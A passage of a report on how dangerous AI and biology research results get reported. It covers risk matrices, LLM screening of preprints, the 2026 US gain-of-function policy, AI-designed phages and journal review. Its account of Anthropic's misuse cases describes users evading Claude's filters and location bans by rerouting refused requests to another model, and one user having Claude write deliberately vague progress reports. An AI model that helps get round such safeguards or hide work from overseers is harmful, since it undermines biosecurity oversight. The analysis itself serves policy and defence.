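| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as the method or sensitive datasets |
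| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

The leaders give the most weight to the risk group but also consider the benefits and the team's written answers. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again, and the leaders check for unexpected hazards.

In an invented example, a university team trains a model to predict which strains of a wheat disease will overcome resistant varieties, so that breeders can prepare. The team answers "maybe" in Part I because the predictions could also help someone choose a strain to spread. The leaders approve the project on condition that the predictions stay on an internal server. Six weeks in, the team gives likelihood scores of 3, 3, 4 and 2, averaging 3. It gives impact scores of 2, 2, 1 and 3, averaging 2, because farmers would notice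 an outbreak early and breeders have other varieties in reserve.

If anchoring leaves these averages unchanged, the project falls into the intermediate group. The team can continue and publish the model's accuracy, but should leave out the method and any sensitive data. If the team later finds that the model works just as well for a crop with no resistant varieties in reserve, it can raise the impact scores in the final assessment, before the paper comes out.

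These numbers are quite rough. Impact scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 would also average 2, even though one of them represents a catastrophe. Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix works badly for rare disasters. It can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold, so they recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases. They tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but give no figures on how consistently different people score the same project.

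A more basic weakness is that a team that sees no hazard can tick "no" at every stage, and the process ends there unless a manager disagrees.

### Harms other than weapons

A biosecurity form will miss some kinds of harm altogether. The framework that Stanford's ethicists wrote for researchers who had asked for help is broader, covering the misuse of AI across biomedical research. Artem Trotsyuk, David Magnus and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, they chose three areas as examples. Someone could use drug-discovery software to make toxic agents, as in the 2022 case. Synthetic data, generated to avoid using real patients' records, could produce false or misleading results. A government could use sensors that passively monitor patients' health to spy on people. Neither a list of pathogens nor RAND's forms would help much in recognising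 the danger of the sensors.

Trotsyuk and colleagues also recommend building precautions into the model, such as restricted access, audits of the data for bias, and enough transparency for people to understand how the model works. They want researchers to do this throughout a project and to consult other people. They also suggest protocols for stopping a project or a user when the risks outweigh the benefits.

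The last step is the vaguest, because Stanford HAI's summary gives no threshold for stopping and doesn't specify who would decide. The precautions can also conflict, because being transparent about a dangerous model may help people copy it. The framework is therefore more useful for broadening what researchers consider than for determining when they should report.

### How much researchers notice

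Both frameworks rely mainly on researchers to spot the danger in their own work. This makes some sense, since researchers see the result first and understand it best. But, like the drug designers, they may have had no training in thinking about misuse. They also have an incentive not to look too closely for danger, because answering "maybe" on a form brings more questions and possibly limits on what they can publish.

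There is little direct evidence on how aware AI researchers are of possible misuse. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a survey of people who work on language technology, included questions on how well their institutions supported them in preventing misuse and what measures they took. Surveys like this can show whether researchers worry about misuse and what they do about it, but they are much less useful for measuring how often researchers overlook it, because someone who has missed a hazard doesn't know to mention it.

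An institution can partly make up for this by having someone outside the team read every form. That person can compare projects and is less attached to any one of them, but usually knows less about the science. The institution also benefits from grants and publications, and under RAND's framework all decisions stay inside the organisation. An outside expert on the review entity helps, but only if the leaders decide to convene the entity.

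### Screening papers with language models

Software can check every paper, including those whose authors noticed nothing to report. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. The search found 2,361 matches, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent.

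GPT-4.1 gave each paper a score from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine cover kinds of DURC, such as making a disease more severe or resistant to treatment, and three cover pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The other five are "governance" criteria that the researchers devised themselves, mostly about whether an abstract reveals practical details. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. An average of 3 or more on any criterion counted as a flag.

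The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 met the threshold for DURC, 142 for pandemic potential and 53 for governance, with some papers in more than one group. Readers can infer little about motives from a flag. For example, one paper that the researchers discuss separately, on how a bat coronavirus might spread to humans, scored high for pandemic potential and for its detail on which species the virus can infect, although its purpose was to protect public health.

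As a check, the researchers scored 500 biology papers that had not matched the search and 500 random papers from a server used mainly in other fields. Both sets scored close to zero, which suggests the method can tell pathogen research from unrelated work. Nobody has yet compared the flags with expert judgements on a large scale, so there are no error rates for the harder task of telling dangerous pathogen research from other pathogen research.

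The scores were not very consistent either. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion. By the researchers' count, eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the level for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest on weaponisation details and routes for making dangerous agents, where mistakes might matter most. Some criteria also have different names in the table of results and the definitions, so it is hard to tell exactly which DURC judgements were reliable.

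The scores depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the matched papers an average score of 1.16, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19, so a cut-off of 3 would probably flag far fewer papers with gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

Like any list of agents, the initial keyword search can miss new ones, and a better model would not fix this. The search could exclude a paper about an AI-designed toxin with no established name before the model processes it. The researchers also left out full texts and code, which tend to contain the details most useful to an attacker.

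False alarms would be common even with a fairly good screen. If GPT-4.1 flagged the same share of all 2,361 matches, it would produce about 550 flags over two years, or roughly five a week. Suppose that 50 of the papers needed a report, which is an invented and generous figure, and that the screen caught all of them. About nine in ten flags would still be false alarms.

Five papers a week is not much work for a biosecurity expert, so this may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a private second look. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which institutional biosafety committees screen submissions to decide which ones experts should see first. Treating each flag as a finding against the author would be much worse. Publishing the flags also creates an attention hazard. Sharma and colleagues have released their annotated dataset so that others can check the work, but a list of papers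 scored for dual-use content could also help an attacker find relevant papers faster.

### What an AI company can see

Software that screens papers can examine a project only after it has been written up, but a company that runs a chatbot may see it much earlier, while a scientist is still planning experiments or applying for funding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's model Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All of these users had bypassed the company's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and did not claim that the researchers intended harm.

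The investigation in the first case began in May 2026, after an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can help with vaccines, but the applicants, apparently civilians, planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developers had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. The company banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

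In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher could use only the weakest ones. The company judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help with analysis and study design. In the third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

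The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

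Intent was hard to judge in all five cases. In a separate post on its biology safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that people do not announce their plans "in a comic book kind of way". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the scientists' names partly because it was uncertain of their aims. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

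Much of Anthropic's suspicion came from the circumstances, such as hidden locations, a military institute and deliberately vague reports. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its location rules, so a scientist in an approved country could presumably have got the same help without anyone reporting it. This suggests that an AI company may be better at noticing concealment than at recognising a dangerous result. Anthropic's suspicions can also be wrong. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot easily check its judgement of the five published cases, because it has withheld most of the identifying details.

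There is also much research that an AI company cannot see. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, and it cannot see work on a competitor's model. If a model has been downloaded, there may be no company monitoring its use. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report academic researchers' warning that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. If nobody checks such a model before release, a user may be the first person to notice a dangerous capability.

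### Results that become dangerous later

Some results are harmless at first and become dangerous only when someone combines them with other data or a better model. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) point out that the type of data used to train a biological AI model is closely tied to what the model can do, including capabilities of biosecurity concern. Measurements of how a few mutations affect a virus might be of little use to an attacker, but a model trained on thousands of such datasets could be useful to one, even though none of the laboratories that supplied the data had an obviously dangerous result to report.

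RAND's final assessment would not catch a danger that comes from combining different laboratories' datasets to train a model, because it takes place before publication and covers one project at a time. The developer who combines the datasets is better placed than the laboratories to see the danger, so it makes sense for the developer to do a new assessment before training the model. Institutions could also review their own earlier decisions. RAND's researchers suggest keeping an internal log of the projects assessed and the reasons for each decision, mainly to improve policies and training. Institutions could also use this log to find old results that deserve another look when a much more capable model comes out.

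## How biosecurity rules make researchers report during a project

A biologist who gets a dangerous result partway through a federally funded US project must stop work and report it, within 24 hours in the most serious cases. These duties come from the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20. Unlike the professional codes, the policy specifies who should receive a report and by when. But it mostly excludes research done only on computers, and its penalties may discourage some of the reporting it requires.

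### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

US policy on dual-use biology largely began with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the National Research Council. It is usually called the Fink report, after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to do much of the reviewing, with a national board to advise them.

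The US government adopted a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in 2012, during the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded for DURC, but only research involving 15 listed agents and toxins. In 2014 a second policy gave universities most of the work of identifying DURC. Investigators using one of the 15 agents had to refer their projects to a university committee, called an institutional review entity, which decided whether the work was DURC. The university then had 30 days to notify the funding agency. Guidance issued in 2017 added a federal review, before funding, of projects likely to produce enhanced pandemic pathogens. The health department panel that conducted these reviews examined only three projects in its first five years.

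The 2024 policy merged these two systems and covered many more agents. Its guidance on in silico research was voluntary, so a university could choose whether to review a computational model that might help someone design a dangerous agent.

It is hard to know how well the 2024 policy would have worked, because institutions had almost no time to use it. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it and suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Any complaints or praise from universities are therefore based mostly on preparing for the policy and very little on real cases.

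### What the 2026 policy requires

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research. Research falls under the ban if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
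2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of 15 agents and covers any harmful microbe or biological toxin. Its consequences are also more severe because it withdraws funding, whereas the earlier policies mostly called for review and precautions.

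Research is "potential DGOF" research if it "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, with similar consequences. Agencies can still fund it after a review confirms that it will not become the banned kind. Most of the paperwork concerns this category.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before any life sciences proposal | The investigator decides whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to the answer in writing | Before submission |
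| The answer is "potential DGOF" | The investigator and the institutional review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis | Before submission |
| An agency is considering funding it | They write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and the independent third-party review body makes a recommendation | 90 days for the review, where practicable |
| The agency funds it | The institutional review entity checks that the team is following the plan | At least once a year |
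| An unreviewed project starts to look like potential DGOF | The investigator halts the work, analyses the risk with the review entity and informs the agency | None given |
| Any project may have become DGOF | The investigator halts the work and notifies the agency, the review entity and the university's designated contact | 24 hours |

The institutional review entity has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The independent third-party review body is a single federal board for all the funding agencies, with experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The board gives the agency a recommendation, and the agency makes the funding decision.

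The board may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. This partly fixes a weakness in RAND's framework, where a team that sees no hazard can tick "no" and get no follow-up. But there is no minimum, so the board could comply by auditing very few. Agencies must also look for risky proposals that investigators wrongly cleared.

A team studying a mild barley virus might find that one variant unexpectedly infects wheat and spreads quickly between plants. The project may never have been meant to change the virus's host, and the original attestation may have been honest. Under the 24-hour rule, the team would still have to stop and send its notices by the next day if the variant might threaten the wheat supply. It couldn't first spend a month finding out how bad the problem is. This seems sensible for a living virus, which could escape during another month of experiments.

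The duty to report depends on who funds the project and the institution. If a charity had paid for the barley project at a university with federal life sciences funding, the university would have to identify the result and report it to its main federal funder, but only in an annual report. A company with no federal funding would have no duty under the policy. The government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal funding later.

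### What should exist by now

The review board was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026, and guidance from the funding agencies within 120 days, by November 17. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up review entities, appoint their designated contacts and write procedures. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, but *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, uses the 120-day limit.

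It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. NIH will lift the suspension only once both the guidance and the board are in place. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 were still waiting in mid-September, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). If a researcher gets a dangerous result before January, their university may not yet have appointed two of the three recipients of the 24-hour notice.

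### The computational exemption

Purely computational research is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if researchers use it to design new forms of biological agent. But the policy applies in full if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of such research and the agent would meet the DGOF or potential DGOF definition.

In the policy, "entity of concern" refers to countries, institutions and people. Zimmer (2026), reporting on the policy for the *New York Times*, mistakenly gives smallpox as an example. A US laboratory could design a frightening virus on its own servers without losing federal support, but an ordinary bioinformatics project would be ineligible for that support if it took place in a country on the government's list.

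Research that is "not prohibited" may still need to be evaluated. Investigators have to evaluate all proposed and ongoing life sciences research, and the definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. So a computational biologist applying for a federal grant probably still has to sign the attestation. But the DGOF definition requires research "with a biological agent", which means a microbe, infectious material, a component of one or a biological toxin. A genome sequence in a computer file doesn't easily fit that definition. The investigator could honestly attest that the project involves no DGOF research, design something dangerous, and have no clear duty to tell anyone.

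Some good arguments support the exemption. A computer file can't infect the person working on it, and a rule covering every model of a virus or protein would overwhelm the review entities with harmless projects. Anyone who wants to use a design as a weapon also has to make it, which gives the authorities another chance to intervene.

The designer and the maker may be different people. Once a team has published a design, someone with no federal grant can try to make it, and the policy does not apply to that person. The government partly recognises this problem elsewhere in the document, where its definition of negative societal consequences can include an information hazard. Officials could therefore count the knowledge gained from a laboratory experiment as part of the danger, but the same knowledge gained from a model would escape review.

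The drug-discovery case is even further outside the policy. Most chemical warfare agents are synthetic chemicals, not biological toxins, so a team that designed new ones would have nothing to report under this policy even if it planned to make them. Other laws restrict chemical weapons but don't give the designers a review entity to consult.

A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including in silico research, but the policy gives no date for any recommendations. NIH is separately rewriting its laboratory safety rules, and Pannu (2025) recommended in testimony to Congress that the rewrite address the use of AI in biological design. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a draft that would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. But the draft applies to research "in laboratory settings", according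 to a summary of the changes by NIH (2026), so it apparently still would not cover a project with no laboratory.

### The AI-designed viruses

The policy had a test case about two weeks later, when *Science* published work on August 6, 2026, by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute who had used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used two models trained on DNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write new genomes based on a well-known virus called ΦX174. According to Zimmer, the models produced about 700,000 candidates, the team made 285 of them, and 16 worked. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, which could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

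The researchers submitted their article in September 2025, so none of the new duties applied during the work. They had some federal funding, including from the health research agency ARPA-H, and a similar project starting now would come under the policy.

The investigator's first duty would begin before the grant application. Training the models and generating the candidate designs would be exempt if the project ended there, but the proposal would also include making the viruses. Before the models had produced any designs, the investigator would therefore have to consider what those designs might do.

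The answer would probably be "no". On a literal reading, a virus that kills bacteria is a biological agent, because the definition covers harm to any "living organism". Overcoming resistance in bacteria might also count as changing which hosts the virus can infect. However, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it is hard to see how killing them could have significant negative consequences for society. The investigator could therefore sign a negative attestation, which the federal board might audit.

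Once laboratory work began, the team would have to keep checking whether its answer was still right. King and colleagues found that their viruses kept to the intended host. If one had unexpectedly spread to other bacteria that matter to people or crops, the team would have had to stop and involve its review entity. If the virus might have met the full DGOF definition, the 24-hour limit would have applied.

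There would be no comparable step before releasing the models. The team published its code, its training data, the new genomes and the versions of Evo it had adapted to this family of viruses. The policy gives universities a general duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the security of research. But it has no procedure for deciding whether a model compromises either, and nobody has to approve the model's release.

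The researchers worked at the biosafety level appropriate for such viruses, took extra precautions, and recommend that future teams consult both safety and security specialists throughout a project. Evo's developers had also left out data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi, and King and colleagues report that this prevented the original Evo 2 from designing them. Brian Hie, who supervised the work, told Zimmer that "we just wanted to be extra careful".

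In a response quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University call the safeguard commendable but warn that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how easy this would be or how much ability it would restore. They want new oversight from NIH and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Common Dreams reports their view that AI can now compose viral genomes but that the governance to steer it safely does not exist.

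Hanke's other objection is probably more damaging to the attestation system. Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts can judge this fairly well for a small change to a familiar virus, but they may have little evidence for judging an AI-designed one. "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Hanke asked Zimmer. The Stanford viruses were relatively easy to judge because they closely resembled a virus that scientists have studied for decades. With a less familiar design, the investigator might have to sign an attestation based on a guess.

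### Is the threshold too vague?

Biologists have similar complaints about ordinary laboratory work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording could make the rules more confusing. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long argued for stricter control of such research. He told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research related to infectious disease.

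The 40 paused projects give these fears some support. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and officials also stopped some antibody research. Officials presumably paused the tuberculosis projects because such research often involves drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. But these pauses came from the 2025 executive order, before the new definitions existed, so they are better evidence of how officials apply a broad outcome list in a hurry than of how the new board will behave. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports infectious disease experts' related worry that limiting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

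The government can reply, in part, that the second condition, about consequences for society, should exclude most tuberculosis and antibody work if reviewers take it seriously. The policy gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, a high threshold. It also excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. The policy is vague partly because it abandoned the list of agents.

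Still, a footnote to the definition of DGOF makes the threshold worse than it needed to be. Under the footnote, readers should weigh the benefits of some research, such as its contribution to new medicines, against the possible harm. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to fund a project, but in a definition used for reporting, it means two investigators could agree about what an experiment will do to a virus and still disagree about whether they have to report it, because one is more hopeful about the resulting vaccine. A better reporting rule would leave the benefits out until the review.

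### Penalties and "just culture"

An investigator or institution may lose current federal funding, and eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, for "failure to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research." Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue for fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In principle, a junior scientist could sue under the Act if their professor ignored a dangerous result.

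The case for penalties is that reporting is expensive for whoever does it. Suppose, using invented figures, a laboratory has a $1 million project that has just produced a banned result, and $9 million in other federal grants over the next five years. If it reports the result, it loses the project. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it could lose all $10 million. A laboratory that cared only about money would report if it put the chance of being caught and fully punished above 10%. If the only penalty were losing the project, it would have no financial reason to report.

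The audits raise that chance by less than one might expect from the 25% figure. Auditors review attestations, which investigators write before a project begins. They may catch someone who described a risky experiment and ticked "no", but they are much less likely to catch an unexpected result recorded only in a laboratory notebook two years later. The government mostly depends on colleagues and the investigator's conscience to learn about such results.

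Penalties also work badly for people who realise late that they should have reported a result. If the same laboratory gets its result in January but doesn't understand what it has made until June, it has already failed to recognise and report the result. Coming forward then could cost it the whole $10 million, whereas silence might cost nothing. A harsher penalty therefore gives the laboratory more reason to report in January but less reason to report in June. Since even experts find these results hard to recognise, quite a few laboratories could realise late.

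"Just culture" is an approach from safety engineering meant to address this problem. Organisations that use it don't punish honest mistakes that people report, but do punish recklessness and concealment. The best-known example is in US aviation, where a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. In 2009 a US government task force on biosafety recommended a voluntary, non-punitive system for reporting incidents at high-containment laboratories.

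Applied to the 2026 policy, this would mean removing the penalty for failing to recognise a result if the researcher reports it promptly after realising. The penalties for false attestations and for hiding a known result could stay. Researchers would then have less reason to look for danger, since ignorance would be a defence, but the government could reduce this problem by protecting only those who had done the required training and regular checks. On balance the change would probably produce more reports, though this prediction rests on incentives and on the example of aviation, where near misses are frequent and the lessons are usually safe to share. Reports of dangerous viruses are less routine, and circulating them can do harm.

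Another way to get more reports may be to specify more clearly what must be reported. According to NIH, its existing rules on laboratory accidents give institutions 30 days to report "significant" problems, violations, accidents and illnesses, and require immediate notice of certain exposures. The draft would instead require reports of specific events, including any confirmed or potential infection acquired in the laboratory and any incident at the two highest containment levels. A technician can recognise these events without guessing what an official would consider significant. Dual-use results are harder to list this simply, but agencies could at least publish worked examples in their guidance.

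### Ethics reviews that cover AI research directly

Some other systems are based on general research ethics, so they cover AI projects that biosecurity rules miss. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who win a grant from a participating programme to write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then comments, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers can't have the money until the process is complete.

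Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, evaluated its first year in 2021. It had handled 41 proposals from an AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to use the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the issues that the panel raised most often. The survey was small, with a margin of error of 37% to 77% around the 58% figure, and researchers may have been polite about the panel because their grants depended on its approval. The survey also measured changes to plans, not whether those changes prevented harm.

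This review would have suited the drug-discovery exercise, but its main limitation for safety reporting is that it happens at the start of a project. If a researcher promises to restrict access to a model and later finds that the model can do something much worse than expected, no equivalent of the 24-hour rule requires them to report the finding.

Germany relies more on advice that researchers can seek at any point. The German Research Foundation and the national academy, the Leopoldina, set up a joint committee on security-relevant research, which supports local ethics committees at universities and research institutes. These local committees cover every discipline, so a computer scientist can consult them about a model. They consider work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. They usually give advice and leave the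 decision to the researcher or the institution. This makes researchers less afraid to ask for help, but the system depends heavily on them recognising the problem and choosing to raise it.

China's system is compulsory and includes duties during a project. Under national measures that took effect in December 2023, institutions that do ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences have to set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members. Researchers need the committee's approval before they begin and have to report changes in ethical risks during the project. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Some projects, including those on highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk, also need a second review by outside experts.

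The list for outside review also includes AI that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes. The debate over GPT-2 showed that research on propaganda tools is a legitimate concern. But a government that censors political speech could use the same review to stop research that embarrasses it, which is a good reason for other countries not to copy the entire list.

| System | Does it cover purely computational AI work? | Duty if the danger appears midway |
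|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2026 | Mostly exempt | Halt, and notify within 24 hours if the work may be DGOF |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Yes, for grants from participating programmes | No comparable duty |
| German committees | Yes, in any discipline | The researcher can ask for advice |
| China's ethics committees | Yes, if ethically sensitive | Report the change in risk to the committee |

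A US university could, on its own, combine the broad scope of Stanford's review with the prompt notice of the federal policy. For example, it could require anyone whose model or dataset turns out to be more dangerous than expected to pause its release and tell a designated contact the next day. For in silico work, pausing the release matters more than halting the research, since the main risk is that the model or dataset gets out. The contact would also need access to people who understand machine learning, because the federal policy requires only life sciences expertise on a university's review entity, and a panel of five virologists might not be able to tell what a model can do.

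## Review before publication: laboratories, journals, preprint servers and conferences

Under the 2026 US policy, a team can design something dangerous on a computer without a clear duty to tell anyone. The first outsider to see the result may be a journal editor, a conference reviewer or a moderator at a preprint server (a website that posts papers before peer review). They can ask for changes or reject the paper, but they almost never reject one for being dangerous, and rejected authors can often publish elsewhere.

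### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publishing a dangerous result concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it spreads poorly between people. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes how the US government funded two groups to find out whether the virus could become more transmissible. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. In late 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

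Supporters of publication hoped that health agencies could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. Opponents feared that the papers would show an adversary how to make a weapon. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which resulted from the Fink report, read both manuscripts. In November 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutation data and the experimental details that would let someone repeat the work. The US health department adopted this advice, though neither journal had to follow it.

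The recommendation ran into practical problems almost immediately. Someone would have had to decide which scientists could see the missing details, but no authority was able and willing to do this because one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A 1985 US directive also left only two options for federally funded research, open publication or classification, and officials could hardly classify work done in ordinary laboratories.

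Export law also complicated publication. Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that US export rules exempt fundamental research only if scientists share it openly, so if a paper is redacted, its authors could need a licence to show the full version to foreign colleagues. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to a US journal.

In February 2012, WHO convened an international group to review unpublished information about the experiments. The group favoured publishing both papers in full, once the parties had worked out how to explain them to the public. Another concern was that governments sharing flu virus samples under a 2011 agreement might stop doing so if others withheld the results.

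NSABB met again in March and changed its advice. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes to the text. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that the vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. The board said that new information had made immediate misuse look less likely and the public health benefits larger. One member disagreed, complaining in a letter leaked to the press that the board had been working out "how to get us out of this difficult situation". Both journals published the papers later that year.

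People still draw different lessons from this. The board withdrew its first recommendation before either paper came out, so nobody knows whether the journals would have complied. Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board, nevertheless told a 2025 workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not heeded it. A safer lesson is that a recommendation to redact is of little use unless a system already exists to give the details to people who need them. In March 2012 the board asked the government to build such a system quickly.

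*Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, the journal would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, then the editor, gave the reasons in evidence for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients, and how a university could keep the information confidential. He also thought that redaction would stop other scientists from checking the result. Under this policy, *Nature* can't easily publish only the safe part of a dangerous paper, so it is mostly left to choose between publishing the paper in full and rejecting it.

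### How journals review papers now

Journals that have a dual-use procedure tend to start by asking the author for information. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, tells authors to disclose whether their study is subject to dual-use regulation "where relevant regulations exist", and to name the authority that approved it. These disclosures are easy to check, but the policy misses any research the regulations don't cover, including purely computational work, which is exempt in the US.

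The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, screens manuscripts itself as well as relying on authors. Its software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of regulated pathogens and toxins. Someone also goes through a set of questions about how others could misuse the work. A flagged manuscript goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes on to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

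Imperiale gave a similar account two years later in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). ASM had set up its committee after the H5N1 dispute. It had still rejected no manuscripts on safety or security grounds, but it had asked authors to make changes.

The available counts from other journals look much the same. They are old, and no one collects them systematically.

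| Journals | Papers submitted | Flagged for extra review | Rejected as too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, a sample from after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | Not given | 6 | 0 |

NSABB itself reviewed only six manuscripts in its first decade or so, including the two on H5N1, and journals eventually published all six.

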